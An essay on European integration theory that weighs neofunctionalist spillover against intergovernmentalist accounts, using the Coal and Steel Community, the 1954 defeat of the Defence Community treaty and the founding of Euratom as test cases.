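# Neofunctionalist and intergovernmentalist accounts of European integration

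## What the two accounts claim and how they can be tested

European integration is the transfer of decisions from European states to common institutions. It began in 1951 with coal and steel and now covers trade, farming, competition law, much environmental regulation and, for most members, the currency. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about what drives it. Neofunctionalism, which the American political scientist Ernst Haas began in 1958, holds that governments that integrate one sector create problems and expectations that push them into integrating the next, so they end up in a closer union than they meant to build. Intergovernmentalism holds that governments choose each step because it suits them at the time, and stop integrating when it no longer does.

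Integration can grow in the number of policy areas it covers and in the amount of authority that governments give up in each. These can change independently, which is one reason the same event can look like an advance to one scholar and a retreat to another.

### From six members to twenty-seven

The European Parliament (2025) begins its timeline of the Union on 9 May 1950, when Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, called on other European countries to combine their coal and steel. Arms makers needed both, and Schuman hoped that sharing them would make another war impossible. France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty for a Coal and Steel Community in 1951. In 1957 the same six signed the two Treaties of Rome. One set up a European Economic Community that would start as a customs union and grow into a common market. The other provided for joint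 research into civilian nuclear energy.

Thirty years later the common market was still unfinished. In the Single European Act of 1986, the members agreed to remove the remaining obstacles to trade and free movement. The Act also extended majority voting among ministers, according to the Council of the EU's history. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the European Union, committed it to a common currency, and added cooperation on foreign policy and home affairs. Euro notes and coins followed in 2002. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed constitution in 2005, and governments instead reformed the institutions through the Lisbon Treaty of 2007. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left on 31 January 2020, the first country to do so. The next year the remaining members began borrowing together, on a scale new to the Union, to fund a pandemic recovery plan worth €806.9 billion.

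The European Union's *Set-up and location* and the European Parliament's *What do the EU institutions do?* describe the membership and duties of the five institutions that matter most to the dispute.

| Institution | Who sits in it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 27 commissioners, one from each country | Proposes laws, manages the budget, checks that countries apply EU law |
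| Council of the EU | National ministers, in different groups by subject | Adopts laws, in most cases jointly with the Parliament |
| European Council | Heads of state or government, with its own president and the Commission's | Sets the general political direction; does not pass ordinary laws |
| European Parliament | 720 members, whom citizens elect every five years | Adopts laws and the budget jointly with the Council; approves the Commission |
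| Court of Justice | Judges | Interprets EU law, often at the request of national courts, and rules on whether countries and EU institutions have obeyed it |

Governments act for themselves in the Council and the European Council. The Commission and the Court are supranational institutions, meaning they can act without the consent of every member government.

Governments give up authority by pooling it or by delegating it. They pool it when they agree to be bound by votes they might lose. The standard example is qualified majority voting in the Council, where a large majority short of unanimity is enough. They delegate it when they hand a decision or task to a supranational institution, as euro countries have handed monetary policy to the European Central Bank.

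The formal rules can mislead, though, because ministers seldom use the majority vote, as Andrew Moravcsik (2018) points out in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*. They usually keep bargaining until the reluctant governments can accept the result, partly because any minister may be the reluctant one next time. This supports intergovernmentalism, of which Moravcsik is the leading proponent. But the possibility of a vote may still have some effect, since a minister who could be outvoted has a reason to settle early.

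### The two accounts

The neofunctionalist idea of spillover, in which integration in one sector leads to integration in others, derives in part from the functionalism of David Mitrany, who set it out between the wars and again in *A Working Peace System* (1943). Mitrany wanted specialised international agencies to take over technical tasks that states could do better together. Experts would run the agencies, the people who benefited would come to support them, and cooperation would spread from task to task without directly challenging sovereignty. Neofunctionalists also started from technical cooperation, but they gave interest groups a much larger role and thought that a single region could develop something closer to common government than a collection of separate agencies.

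In the neofunctionalist account, the main actors are firms, trade unions, other organised interests and the officials of the common institutions, all acting for their own advantage. Haas wrote that "'Good Europeans' are not the main creators of the regional community." Groups came to support common institutions when they calculated that these would serve them better than national ones. Earlier integration is the main cause of further integration, because a partly integrated economy creates problems that nobody planned for, and supranational officials use them to broker new agreements. *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) describes the course that neofunctionalists expect as jagged. They expect that crises may delay integration or even set it back, but that the trend over time will be upward, because people with poor information and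 short horizons keep running into unforeseen problems and by then have invested too much to turn back.

Intergovernmentalists explain European integration by the decisions of national governments. In Stanley Hoffmann's version, from the 1960s, governments guard their sovereignty and will integrate their economies but not their diplomacy or defence. In Moravcsik's later version, liberal intergovernmentalism, governments chiefly pursue the economic interests of powerful domestic groups. They bargain with one another over those interests and set up institutions to hold each other to the deal.

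In the intergovernmentalist account, the causes of change lie mostly outside the institutions. *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* (Moravcsik, 2005) lists several, including the growth of trade in similar goods between industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s, the currency swings and mobile capital of the 1970s and 1980s, and the collapse of Communism. Integration advances when national interests converge, but it has no built-in tendency to increase and can stop. Moravcsik thought in 2005 that it more or less had.

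The two camps agree on much. Both see producers' interests as the main force behind integration, so evidence that industry lobbied for a treaty does not favour either account. Moravcsik reports that by 2004 Haas was arguing that no real difference remained between neofunctionalism and liberal intergovernmentalism. Moravcsik took this as a sign of how vague neofunctionalism had become.

Two other schools are relevant to the dispute. Historical institutionalists explain how earlier decisions constrain later governments because they have unforeseen effects and are hard to reverse. Postfunctionalists hold that integration slows or reverses when it becomes an issue in mass politics and provokes feelings of national identity.

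### Why a signed treaty proves so little

Every new EU treaty needs the approval of every member state, so neofunctionalists and intergovernmentalists both expect every government to have signed it. The signatures do not show whether the governments chose freely or had few alternatives because of their own earlier agreements.

The usual choice of evidence makes the two accounts even harder to test. Studies of treaty conferences will find presidents and prime ministers in charge, since these conferences are meetings of governments. In *The Path to European Integration*, a founding text of historical institutionalism in this field, Pierson (1994) argues that intergovernmentalists have concentrated on these grand bargains and neglected the years in between, when officials and judges fill in the detail. He compares the two approaches to a photograph and a film, conceding that the intergovernmentalist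 account makes good sense at any given moment but arguing that governments have far less room to move when viewed over a long period. Moravcsik objects that neofunctionalists also select their evidence, returning to the few cases that support their account, above all the Court.

Governments' motives are also hard to establish. Pierson observes that, after the event, one can almost always attribute to a government some set of preferences that makes the outcome look like what it wanted. He cites Peter Lange's explanation that the poorer states accepted the agreement on social policy at Maastricht because they got side payments in return. Pierson says this may well be correct, but that Lange gave no evidence of such a trade.

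Neofunctionalists have also had room to fit their theory to contrary evidence. The Economic Community of 1957 had weaker central institutions than the earlier Coal and Steel Community, which should have counted against Haas's theory. According to Moravcsik, Haas instead widened his definition of "supranational" to cover any step toward integration. If every such step confirms the theory, only a standstill could count against it, and neofunctionalists later introduced terms to describe standstills as well.

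### Evidence that would separate them

Better evidence is available on four questions: where preferences came from, what officials contributed, whether outcomes went beyond what governments wanted, and whether governments could undo those outcomes. Moravcsik posed versions of the first three in 2005, and the fourth comes from Pierson's work.

Historians can often establish when and why a government began to want a particular step. Evidence that industry wanted a common market because trade was already changing favours the intergovernmentalists, while evidence that industry came to want it through experience of the Coal and Steel Community favours Haas. Moravcsik argues that most of the post-war shift in trade was over well before the Community had finished cutting its tariffs. He adds that national positions have stayed remarkably stable. France, he says, has wanted subsidised markets for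 its farm surpluses since 1950, while Germany and Britain have favoured freer trade in manufactures. But he grants that the Community added to the trade, and exporters who owe part of their business to integration will then lobby for more of it. With each decade, this makes it harder to distinguish causes that arose outside the Community from those that integration itself produced.

The presence of officials at a successful negotiation is weak evidence that they influenced it. Commission staff often pressed for further integration, and integration often followed, but their efforts may have been futile or redundant. Moravcsik's stricter standard is that officials have real influence only when they provide information, expertise or legitimacy that governments lacked and could not have found for themselves. He expects this to be rare, since governments have large civil services and every reason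 to negotiate well. Among the major bargains up to 1992, he finds only one, the Single European Act, in which the Commission's initiative may have played an important part. The standard is fair but hard to apply, because it requires judging how a negotiation would have gone without the official. Archives help somewhat, since they can show who had a proposal first and whether national ministries had already done the same analysis.

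Pierson gives several reasons to expect outcomes to differ from intentions. Leaders care more about the next election than about sovereignty in twenty years, they cannot foresee how rules in one field will affect another, and their successors may want something else. Testing this is hard because a scholar has to show what negotiators knew at the time, which is disputed in the case of the common agricultural policy. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, treated its overproduction and high subsidies as an unintended result in which governments had trapped themselves. Moravcsik replies that governments knew what would happen and rejected expert advice because lower subsidies were politically unpalatable, particularly in Germany. Even if he is right, later governments, which inherited the cost, might not have made the same choice.

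Officials who seem independent are also not always so. Lisa Martin, whom Pierson quotes, argued that officials anticipate the reactions of the governments they serve and adjust in advance. Governments can then keep control without intervening openly, so an absence of clashes does not show whether officials were obedient or independent. Cases in which an institution acted against governments' known wishes are better evidence. Pierson pointed out that Moravcsik himself accepted in 1993 that the Court's decisions had gone beyond what most governments foresaw or desired.

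Another test is whether governments can undo results they regret, as they should be able to if they are in control. Pierson thinks the rules make this difficult, because where a change needs unanimity, a single contented government can preserve an arrangement that all the others have come to dislike, and the Commission's monopoly on proposing laws is a further obstacle. Firms and citizens also build their plans around existing policy, which makes it harder to abandon. Pierson judged in 1994 that this had made leaving "virtually unthinkable". Britain's departure showed that a member state could leave, though not that leaving was easy.

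Moravcsik agrees that withdrawal is extremely difficult in practice, but he attributes this to the large advantages that states gain from cooperation. Both accounts can therefore explain why members stay. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether a government would join again today if it were starting from nothing. If it would, the benefits explain its membership well enough, but if it would not, and stays only because leaving would be too damaging, Pierson has the better explanation.

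None of this is likely to refute either account outright. Hooghe and Marks, who founded postfunctionalism and so have a stake in the debate, call neofunctionalism, intergovernmentalism and postfunctionalism schools rather than grand theories, and write that these schools "resist decisive falsification". They do think that researchers can draw conflicting hypotheses from the schools and test those against each other. In 2005 Moravcsik judged neofunctionalism more harshly. He considered it meaningless to call the whole framework true or false, and thought that most of its separate claims failed once someone stated them precisely. Yet he too wanted to test the claims one at a time, and such tests can support each account on different questions. On the euro crisis, Hooghe and Marks conclude that intergovernmentalists explain the terms of each rescue, while neofunctionalists explain why governments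 had an incomplete currency union to rescue in the first place.

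## The Coal and Steel Community and the theory of spillover

Haas developed neofunctionalism by studying the early Coal and Steel Community, where spillover should have been most likely to occur. *The Uniting of Europe* (Haas, 1958) follows the Community from 1950 to 1957, by which time its six members had agreed to create a general common market.

### What the six governments combined, and why

Schuman kept his proposal of 9 May 1950 narrow. He asked for action on "one limited but decisive point": France and Germany, with any other European country that wished to join, would place their coal and steel under a common High Authority whose decisions bound them. But he openly called the plan "a first step in the federation of Europe" in the full text, available on the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* page. At least some of the founders therefore meant integration to go further,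 so neofunctionalists cannot count all of the later integration as unintended.

France also had more pressing reasons. Jean Monnet, who ran the French plan for post-war reconstruction and drafted Schuman's proposal, wanted secure supplies for French industry, above all coking coal from the Ruhr, Germany's main mining district, for making steel. An international authority supervised the Ruhr while the Allies occupied Germany. But *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) points out that by 1949 the United States clearly intended to create a German state largely free of such control. At a time of shortage, a sovereign Germany could have decided alone which of its neighbours got coal and steel.

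West Germany wanted equal status, and the High Authority would govern French and German industry on the same terms. *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan* (Kriesberg, 1960) reports that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's party presented the plan as a recognition of German equality. Kriesberg approached thirty business and union leaders in the coal and steel industries in 1956 and 1957. The businessmen recalled hoping that the plan would rid them of the Ruhr authority and the occupiers' limits on steel production.

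Six foreign ministers signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) in Paris on 18 April. The treaty let the High Authority fine firms, fund or prohibit investments, and approve or block mergers. Firms had to publish their prices and charge all customers alike, and carriers had to charge steel firms the same rates regardless of nationality. Monnet had wanted a highly independent planning body, but the Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers to control it. The High Authority therefore needed the Council's assent for major measures, including its strongest, production quotas in a "manifest crisis". The treaty also set up a court, an assembly of national parliamentarians, and a Consultative Committee of employers, unions and industrial consumers.

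### Haas's definition and his evidence

Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift "their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" that has or claims authority over the existing states. He expected the process to end in a new political community on top of the old ones. Leon Lindberg, who applied the theory to the Economic Community in 1963, left out loyalties and named no end point. In *Neofunctionalism*, Niemann and Schmitter (2009) consider Lindberg's definition the more cautious one. It is also easier to test, because an outsider can see that a union official has started lobbying the High Authority but can only guess whether the official's loyalties have shifted too.

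Haas looked for this shift among parties, trade unions and industry associations, and the German Social Democrats were one of his main examples. They had opposed the treaty, arguing that a body with only half of Germany in it could not be truly European, that it gave parliaments too little say, and that it integrated only parts of the economy. *The French Socialist and German Social Democratic Parties* (Shaev 2012) explains that they also thought they had a better chance of achieving full employment and public ownership at home. The French Socialists, by contrast, expected the High Authority to strengthen workers in the two industries. After ratification, both parties worked to protect workers' interests inside the Community. In 1955 the Social Democrats joined a committee of parties and unions that Monnet had founded to campaign for European unity, and in 1957 they voted for the Treaties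 of Rome. By then they had also lost two national elections to Adenauer, so those defeats, as well as their experience of the Community, could explain the change.

Kriesberg's interviews are a useful check on Haas, because he asked people directly what had changed their minds. Of the eleven union leaders whose views he could classify, eight had first opposed the Community and now favoured it, and three had favoured it all along. They mentioned the High Authority's grants for miners' housing and its studies, which helped them in wage bargaining by showing that German workers lived less well than workers in most of the other member countries. They had also gained a part in international economic policy through the Consultative Committee. This fits Haas's account well. Union leaders came to support the Community because it was useful to them, and those who took part in its work most were generally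 the most favourable.

By contrast, of the sixteen businessmen whom Kriesberg could classify, five had become less approving and only one more so. They complained of forms, reports and supervision by a new authority. Many still wanted further steps toward European union, but without another powerful High Authority. The sample is small, and the comparison relies on people's memory of what they had thought in 1950. Still, it suggests that experience of integration can make people want it to cover more areas while giving less power to officials. Governments made roughly that choice in 1957. Under the earlier treaty, the High Authority could fine firms and governments for non-compliance or withhold payments from them. The new Commission could only take a government to court for a ruling that the government had failed in its obligations.

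Haas's reading of the Community's day-to-day record was more contentious. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms were not following its price rules, and it allowed them to depart from their published prices by up to 2.5 per cent. Haas thought this showed flexibility, but the economist William Diebold, writing in 1959, thought the Community could not enforce its own rules. French and Italian steel producers challenged the change in the Community's court, which declared it illegal. Haas also cited the growing trade in coal and steel between members as evidence of a common market, though Diebold found little sign that the Community itself had changed where firms produced or sold.

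### Three kinds of spillover

Haas used "spillover" to mean both the spread of integration and the force behind it. In 1963 Lindberg defined it more exactly as a situation in which people who have taken a step toward a goal can secure that goal only by taking further steps, which in turn create a need for still more. This definition depends on people wanting the original goal, because otherwise they have no reason to go further. Later scholars divided the idea into functional, political and cultivated spillover.

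Functional spillover comes from technical links between sectors, and the standard example is transport. Freight is a large part of the price of coal and steel. If governments abolish a tariff but railways charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal, home producers keep much of their protection. Governments that want a real common market therefore have to regulate freight rates together. Rates depend on how each state finances its railways, so common rules on rates give governments a reason to adopt a common transport policy.

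Railways did go on favouring local producers, despite the treaty. In December 1954 the assembly called for the Community's powers to extend to transport, gas, electricity and nuclear energy. But governments rejected proposals for a transport community, and although they made a common transport policy an aim of the Treaty of Rome, they were very slow to produce one. Alter and Steinberg argue that this was because governments cared about jobs and growth in their own industries and preferred to keep their markets separate. On that view, discriminatory freight rates didn't obstruct what governments wanted, so the rates put no pressure on them.

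In 1958 Haas treated functional spillover as more or less automatic. He assumed that the sectors of a modern economy depend on one another too closely for governments to integrate one and leave the rest, and he predicted a political community before the end of the Economic Community's twelve-year transitional period. Neofunctionalists had stopped predicting an end point by the early 1960s, and in the mid-1970s Haas called the whole theory obsolete. Niemann and Schmitter, who have each revised the theory, now hold that functional links matter only when decision-makers find them compelling. They think this is most likely when the original goal is important to the decision-makers and the link to the next sector is strong. Their version is more plausible than Haas's, but much of the explanation then depends on why governments cared about the goal.

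Political spillover works through organised interests. Once the High Authority was making decisions about prices, mergers and investment in coal and steel, unions and firms had reason to organise at the same level. The unions of the six countries formed a joint body, the Committee of Twenty-One, and the Christian unions formed their own federation. Haas expected such groups to discover common interests with their foreign colleagues, value what the Community did for them, and press their own governments for more. Lindberg gave more weight to civil servants, who he expected would get used to looking for joint solutions over hundreds of committee meetings. Both men assumed that people act from self-interest but can change their minds about where it lies, that governments respond to organised groups, and that the general public will leave the matter to them. They also seem to have taken steady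 economic growth for granted.

Firms used the new institutions. The court heard 226 coal and steel cases between 1953 and 1963, many of them brought by firms or governments to challenge the High Authority or another country's policies. German steelmakers, for example, spent five years fighting Italy's failure to publish its road haulage rates. Haas described this kind of shift in political activity, but firms can sue to protect their sales without feeling any loyalty to the court. The number of cases then fell, from an average of 31 a year between 1958 and 1963 to between five and six a year in the rest of the decade. Alter and Steinberg suggest this may be because the High Authority was by then doing little worth contesting. European steel producers did not have an association with real power to bargain over output until 1976, and even then Alter and Steinberg find no sign of the change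 of loyalties that Haas had expected.

Cultivated spillover is the work of officials. Haas thought that governments negotiating alone tend to settle for whatever the least willing will accept, but that a mediator with some standing can link issues so that each government gives way on one and gains on another. Monnet tried this in the spring of 1955, as he prepared to leave the presidency of the High Authority. According to the historian Loth, in *60 Years ago*, Monnet had planned to extend the Community to transport and the rest of the energy sector, and to add an organisation for nuclear energy. The Dutch disliked further integration by sector, and the West German government was not keen on the nuclear plan. France had some interest in nuclear cooperation but feared a common market. Monnet and Pierre Uri, the High Authority's chief economist, drafted a proposal that combined a nuclear community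 with a common market, so that the Dutch and Germans would accept the nuclear community to get the market, and the French would accept the market to get the nuclear community. Whether governments would have found this combination without Monnet is disputed.

The idea of cultivated spillover assumes that officials want larger powers for their institutions and that governments will trade concessions rather than veto what they dislike. Kriesberg noticed that the Community's treaty helped such officials by limiting the Community's powers in great detail. When anyone complained about the Community's work, supporters could blame these limits and recommend more integration as the solution.

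### From coal and steel to the common market

Neofunctionalists regard the general common market as their theory's first success. The High Authority had been at work for less than three years when the six foreign ministers met at Messina in June 1955 to discuss the proposals that grew out of Monnet's draft. They agreed only to set up a committee of experts led by a political figure, and after the conference the governments chose Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister. His committee did the preparatory work for the Treaties of Rome. High Authority representatives advised its steering committee throughout, while people from other European organisations attended only when needed. Some of the delegates already knew Spaak from Coal and Steel Community work. Negotiators later used the 1951 treaty as a template and copied its procedure for national courts to ask the European court to interpret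 the law.

The idea of a common market, however, came from outside coal and steel. Johan Willem Beyen, the Dutch foreign minister, had argued for an economic community during talks on a political union in 1952 and 1953. The common market for coal opened only in February 1953, so he can hardly have got the idea from seeing it work. When Monnet proposed more integration by sector in April 1955, Beyen replied within days that this would hurt consumers and the sectors left outside, and would probably produce new cartels. He wanted a customs union covering the whole economy, and he deleted the reference to the Coal and Steel Community from Monnet's draft. Spaak's experts later rejected an enlarged Coal and Steel Community as unachievable and partly undesirable.

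Organised interests also did not push for the common market everywhere. According to Loth, the French government was wary of a plan that threatened to bring protests from every business and labour organisation. In France, which had proposed the Coal and Steel Community, this was the opposite of what political spillover should have produced after the Community had operated for several years.

A neofunctionalist can reply that Beyen's complaint was a case of functional pressure. He objected to integration by sector because it pushed costs onto the sectors left outside, and his remedy was to integrate those too. This reply has some merit, and the German Social Democrats had made a similar objection to partial integration. But the Dutch had their own reasons for wanting a wider market. And if the theory is confirmed both when governments extend integration by sector and when they reject it for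 something else, it is hard to see what they could have done in 1955, other than nothing, that would count against it. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the Coal and Steel Community provided experienced people, a model treaty and a habit of working together among the same six countries, which made a common market easier to negotiate once governments wanted one.

### Milward and the rescue of the nation state

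Alan Milward, a British economic historian, argued in *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992) that Haas had misunderstood what integration was for. In Milward's account, European states came out of the war discredited, and their governments had to win back their citizens' allegiance by providing jobs, growth and welfare. They gave up powers only where they could not provide these things alone. Integration therefore strengthened the nation state, and states did not intend to give up their citizens' loyalty. The Coal and Steel Community served national reconstruction, above all the French plan to expand steelmaking with German coal.

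Governments' actions after 1951 mostly support Milward's account of their motives. France gave its steel firms cheap loans and controlled domestic prices in breach of the treaty. Germany helped its own firms with tax credits. Italy negotiated five years of protection, kept its exemptions for longer, and raised its steel output from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to more than 9 million in 1961. It is less clear that the Community rescued anyone. American coking coal became cheap and plentiful, so the access to the Ruhr that France had bargained for did not matter much. Alter and Steinberg conclude that the six countries' steel industries would look much the same if the Community had never existed, though they do think it gave Germany's neighbours lasting political reassurance.

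Niemann and Schmitter call it somewhat unfair to fault neofunctionalism over the origins of integration, because the theory is about what happens once common institutions exist. They concede that the criticism has some force against Haas's early ambition to explain integration in general. Haas would not have been surprised that the founders were pursuing national interests, since he expected everyone involved to act from self-interest. The disagreement is about whether the Community later changed how governments and firms saw their interests. Some German union leaders did come to see theirs differently, but the steel policies of the three large governments show little sign of such a change.

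### The coal glut of 1959

The Community's designers had worried about scarcity, but by 1959 there was too much coal. World prices were falling, and stocks were piling up at the mines. Belgium had the worst trouble. The High Authority asked the Council of Ministers to declare a manifest crisis, which would have allowed it to impose production and import quotas. This was close to an ideal test for functional spillover because the sector was already integrated, the problem crossed borders, and the treaty contained a remedy.

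On 14 May, France, Germany and Italy voted against the plan. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it, though the Luxembourg minister did so only after repeated requests for a clear answer. The plan could have passed despite opposition from either France or Germany, the two biggest coal producers, but not from both. *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (Laybourn, 1959), a report in *Le Monde*, gives the French minister Jean-Marcel Jeanneney's explanation that most of his colleagues did not think the crisis was general and expected it to pass. He also said that a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual firms. The opposition reflected conflicting national interests, which *Time* described at the time. Germany preferred tariffs on coal from outside the Community, Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal, and the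 French suspected that production limits would help Belgian miners at the expense of their own.

Belgium had threatened to close off its coal market if the ministers did nothing, and the same evening they agreed on an aid package that the High Authority had drawn up. They raised support for partly unemployed Belgian miners from $2 million to $5 million and allowed Belgium to subsidise its coal under High Authority supervision. The High Authority would also pay part of the labour costs of closing mines.

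Neofunctionalists can point to this package as evidence that the High Authority remained useful. Kriesberg adds that the High Authority and the German government worked out a programme for displaced miners that the coal union's leaders could accept. But the High Authority was now helping governments with national measures, after they had refused it the power to act for the Community as a whole. Lindberg's theory allowed for such a refusal, since he held that spillover required member states to have the will to proceed. This description is accurate, but it concedes a great deal to intergovernmentalists, who say that the will of governments was what needed explaining.

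Later events offer the theory some support. In 1981 governments did declare a manifest crisis, this time in steel, and accepted compulsory quotas on about 80 per cent of steel products. They had spent the previous years on expensive national rescues that failed, so their turn to the common institution resembles what neofunctionalists expect. Alter and Steinberg give other reasons, including pressure from the United States over cheap steel exports. The treaty was also due to expire after fifty years, which made it safer to give extraordinary powers to the Commission, which had replaced the High Authority. When steel fell into recession again in the early 1990s, firms in several countries asked for the same treatment, but governments refused, and they let the treaty lapse in 2002.

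Integration continued in other fields while the High Authority was failing to win support for most of its proposals on coal and steel. In the 1960s the six completed their customs union ahead of schedule and built a common agricultural policy. Niemann and Schmitter stress that setbacks of this period did not stop European institutions from gaining tasks and authority in the longer run. That is true of the Community as a whole, but Haas made a stronger claim in 1958, when he expected the success of one integrated sector to draw in the others.

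## The failed Defence Community and the stalled atomic energy community

In the 1950s the six governments of the Coal and Steel Community also tried to integrate their armies and their atomic energy. The treaty for a common army never came into force. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) started work in 1958, but its members kept most nuclear decisions for themselves. Neither attempt led to integration in further sectors, though for different reasons, and this is a problem for Haas's theory.

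### The Pleven Plan and the treaty of 1952

After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, the United States asked its allies to plan for West German rearmament. Monnet modelled his response on the Schuman Plan. According to *The failure of the European Defence Community (EDC)*, from the Luxembourg online archive CVCE, he took a scheme for supranational defence to René Pleven, the French prime minister, who put it to the National Assembly on 24 October.

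The *Text of the Pleven Plan* (1950) proposed a European army with a complete fusion of men and equipment, rather than "a mere grouping together of national military units". Each country's soldiers would join at the level of the smallest possible unit. A European defence minister would control the army as a national minister controls a national one, with a common budget and common arms programmes, and would answer to the member governments and a European assembly. States that already had armies could keep whatever part they did not integrate. West Germany had no army, so all its soldiers would have served in the European one.

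German negotiators removed much of this inequality before the six governments signed the treaty in May 1952. Mourlon-Druol, a historian at the European University Institute, notes that West Germany would now have its own defence ministry, and that a board would replace the single commissioner, who would very probably have been French. The treaty kept the common budget and joint arms programmes. It also required each country to spend 15 per cent of its contribution outside its own borders. Parsons (2002) suggests in *Showing Ideas as Causes* that this rule would have helped French aircraft and electronics firms.

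A common army raised the question of who would govern it. The Coal and Steel Community's assembly drafted a treaty for a political community that would cover defence as well as coal and steel. It would have had a directly elected chamber, a senate chosen by national parliaments, and an executive accountable to both houses.

The Defence Community came too early to be spillover from coal and steel, though it looks like a rapid case of it. Pleven announced the plan six months before the six states signed the coal and steel treaty, and they signed the defence treaty before the High Authority had begun work, so nobody could yet have learned anything from running a common coal market. Monnet reused the coal and steel design in response to the Korean War.

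### The vote of August 1954

By the summer of 1954 West Germany and the three Benelux countries had ratified the treaty, and Italy was ready to do the same but was waiting for France. French prime ministers had repeatedly postponed the vote. Deschamps (1997), in *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*, describes how the last of them, Pierre Mendès France, asked the other five signatories to make the treaty less supranational. They refused, and he then declined to make the vote a question of confidence in his government.

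The Assembly never voted on the treaty itself. Opponents proposed a motion to dispose of it without a full debate. Mendès France persuaded them to withdraw the motion, but it was reintroduced the next day. According to Papers Past's *FINAL VOTE*, a newspaper report of the time, Édouard Herriot, a veteran of the centrist Radical party, told the deputies that the Defence Community "would mean the end of France". On 30 August the motion passed by 319 votes to 264, and the Communists stood and sang the national anthem.

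The Communists and Gaullists opposed the treaty but could not have defeated it alone. The Socialists split, with 50 for the treaty and 53 against. The Radicals and a small allied party split 41 to 44, and the conservative Independents 66 to 28. These divided parties supplied 125 of the 319 votes against the treaty. Only Schuman's Christian Democrats stayed united in favour, after expelling several members.

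Historians usually attribute the defeat to changes since 1950. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended, so German rearmament seemed less urgent. France was losing a war in Indochina, and American pressure to ratify annoyed many deputies. Mourlon-Druol adds that the 1951 elections had strengthened the treaty's opponents and that parliament disliked the concessions to Germany. In *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, Skogmar (1999) mentions that influential people in France also objected because they thought the treaty would prevent the country from building nuclear weapons.

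Parsons doubts that these events changed many minds. He finds that French politicians held the same positions throughout. Some wanted supranational institutions, others looser cooperation led by France and Britain, and others traditional alliances. But the governing coalition broke up in March 1952 over church schools and social policy. More than fifty Socialist critics of the treaty then went into opposition, so they no longer had to support the government. Parsons reports that many observers believe the treaty could have passed if it had come to a vote in early 1952.

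Parsons also has the better evidence on public opinion. Mourlon-Druol describes the French public as deeply opposed to the Defence Community, but Parsons cites a July 1954 poll in which 36 per cent approved of it, 31 per cent opposed it and the rest had no opinion.

Deputies did not divide along economic lines either. Marcel Dassault, an aircraft manufacturer and Gaullist deputy, opposed the treaty even though it promised his industry guaranteed contracts. The steel and textile associations campaigned for rejection, yet some of the conservatives who normally spoke for them supported ratification. These positions count against any account, neofunctionalist or intergovernmentalist, in which producers' interests decide the outcome.

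The six and Britain drafted a replacement within four weeks. The Western European Union had a council of ministers and a consultative assembly, and it supervised limits on German arms production, but it had no supranational powers. Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The French Assembly at first rejected this arrangement too, and accepted it only when Mendès France made it a confidence vote. In May 1955 West Germany joined NATO with the right to a national army, and the other members kept theirs. As Mourlon-Druol points out, these terms gave West Germany much more than the treaty the Assembly had turned down. The plan for a political community lapsed along with the European army.

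### Why Monnet turned to the atom

To avoid repeating the experience, Monnet proposed in early 1955 an atomic community that would be exclusively peaceful and treat France and Germany as equals. According to Skogmar, Monnet thought governments would accept it because atomic energy promised so much and the field had no vested interests. In coal and steel he had faced established firms that disliked supervision, but civil nuclear power hardly existed yet.

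Hopes for atomic power were widespread. Energy cost about twice as much in Western Europe as in the United States, and at Messina the six foreign ministers predicted "a new industrial revolution" from atomic power. Sharing the expense of research made obvious sense, and Monnet also counted on French fears of a separate German programme. But when a vice-president of the High Authority visited Washington in April 1955, officials told him that atomic power would not be economic for a considerable time.

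People who knew the field were less enthusiastic. Parsons, drawing in part on Lawrence Scheinman's 1965 study of French atomic policy, finds that most French experts would rather have worked with the British, who were far ahead. Pierre Guillaumat, who directed France's secret military programme, called Euratom "dangerous nonsense". German industry suspected a French attempt to impose state planning. Franz-Josef Strauss, the German minister for atomic energy, joked that without Britain, Euratom would have five blind members and a half-blind one, France. Adenauer overruled such objections because he thought nuclear cooperation was crucial to relations with France.

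The French government specifically wanted a plant to enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion of the isotope that fissions most readily. Enriched uranium was useful for both reactors and bombs, but a plant was extremely expensive. France had asked Britain for the technology, but in February 1955 the British replied that the Americans objected. A European community might instead share the cost of building a plant.

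### What the 1957 treaty pooled

The hardest question was whether France could still build a bomb. In January 1956 Monnet's committee of parties and unions demanded a purely peaceful Euratom, which would have ruled out national nuclear weapons. As a compromise, Spaak suggested that no member would test bombs for five years, after which Euratom would vote on whether members could make them. The French parliament backed Euratom in July by 332 votes to 181, but only after the government had assured it that the weapons programme would continue. In November Adenauer accepted that France could do the research needed for an explosion within four years. The six later agreed that Euratom's inspectors would stay out of defence installations. Euratom could therefore inspect all of Germany's nuclear industry, but only the parts of France's that France classed as civil.

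The treaty gave Euratom broad powers over civil nuclear material but qualified them. Euratom received a monopoly on buying and selling nuclear fuel, which was meant to give every member fair access, and its inspectors would check that nobody diverted the fuel to other uses. But members could buy elsewhere if Euratom could not supply enough at a reasonable price. Euratom also became the formal owner of fissile material. Adenauer conceded this only in return for a clause giving states and firms an unlimited right to use and consume the material, subject to safety rules, which for a company running a reactor was close to owning the fuel.

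The treaty also provided for Euratom to do its own research, including at a Joint Research Centre. But Deschamps (1997) stresses in *Why the EAEC failed* that Euratom had no authority to merge or coordinate national research, so the members kept duplicating one another's work.

### National reactors and American fuel

The United States promoted Euratom but removed one of France's main reasons for wanting it, a shared European plant for enriching uranium. American officials hoped that a supranational Euratom would bind West Germany to the West and make nuclear weapons easier to control, yet they would not share enrichment technology. They offered enriched uranium instead, and in November 1956 they published a list of low prices for it. France's five partners then had little reason to pay for a European plant, and France decided to build its own.

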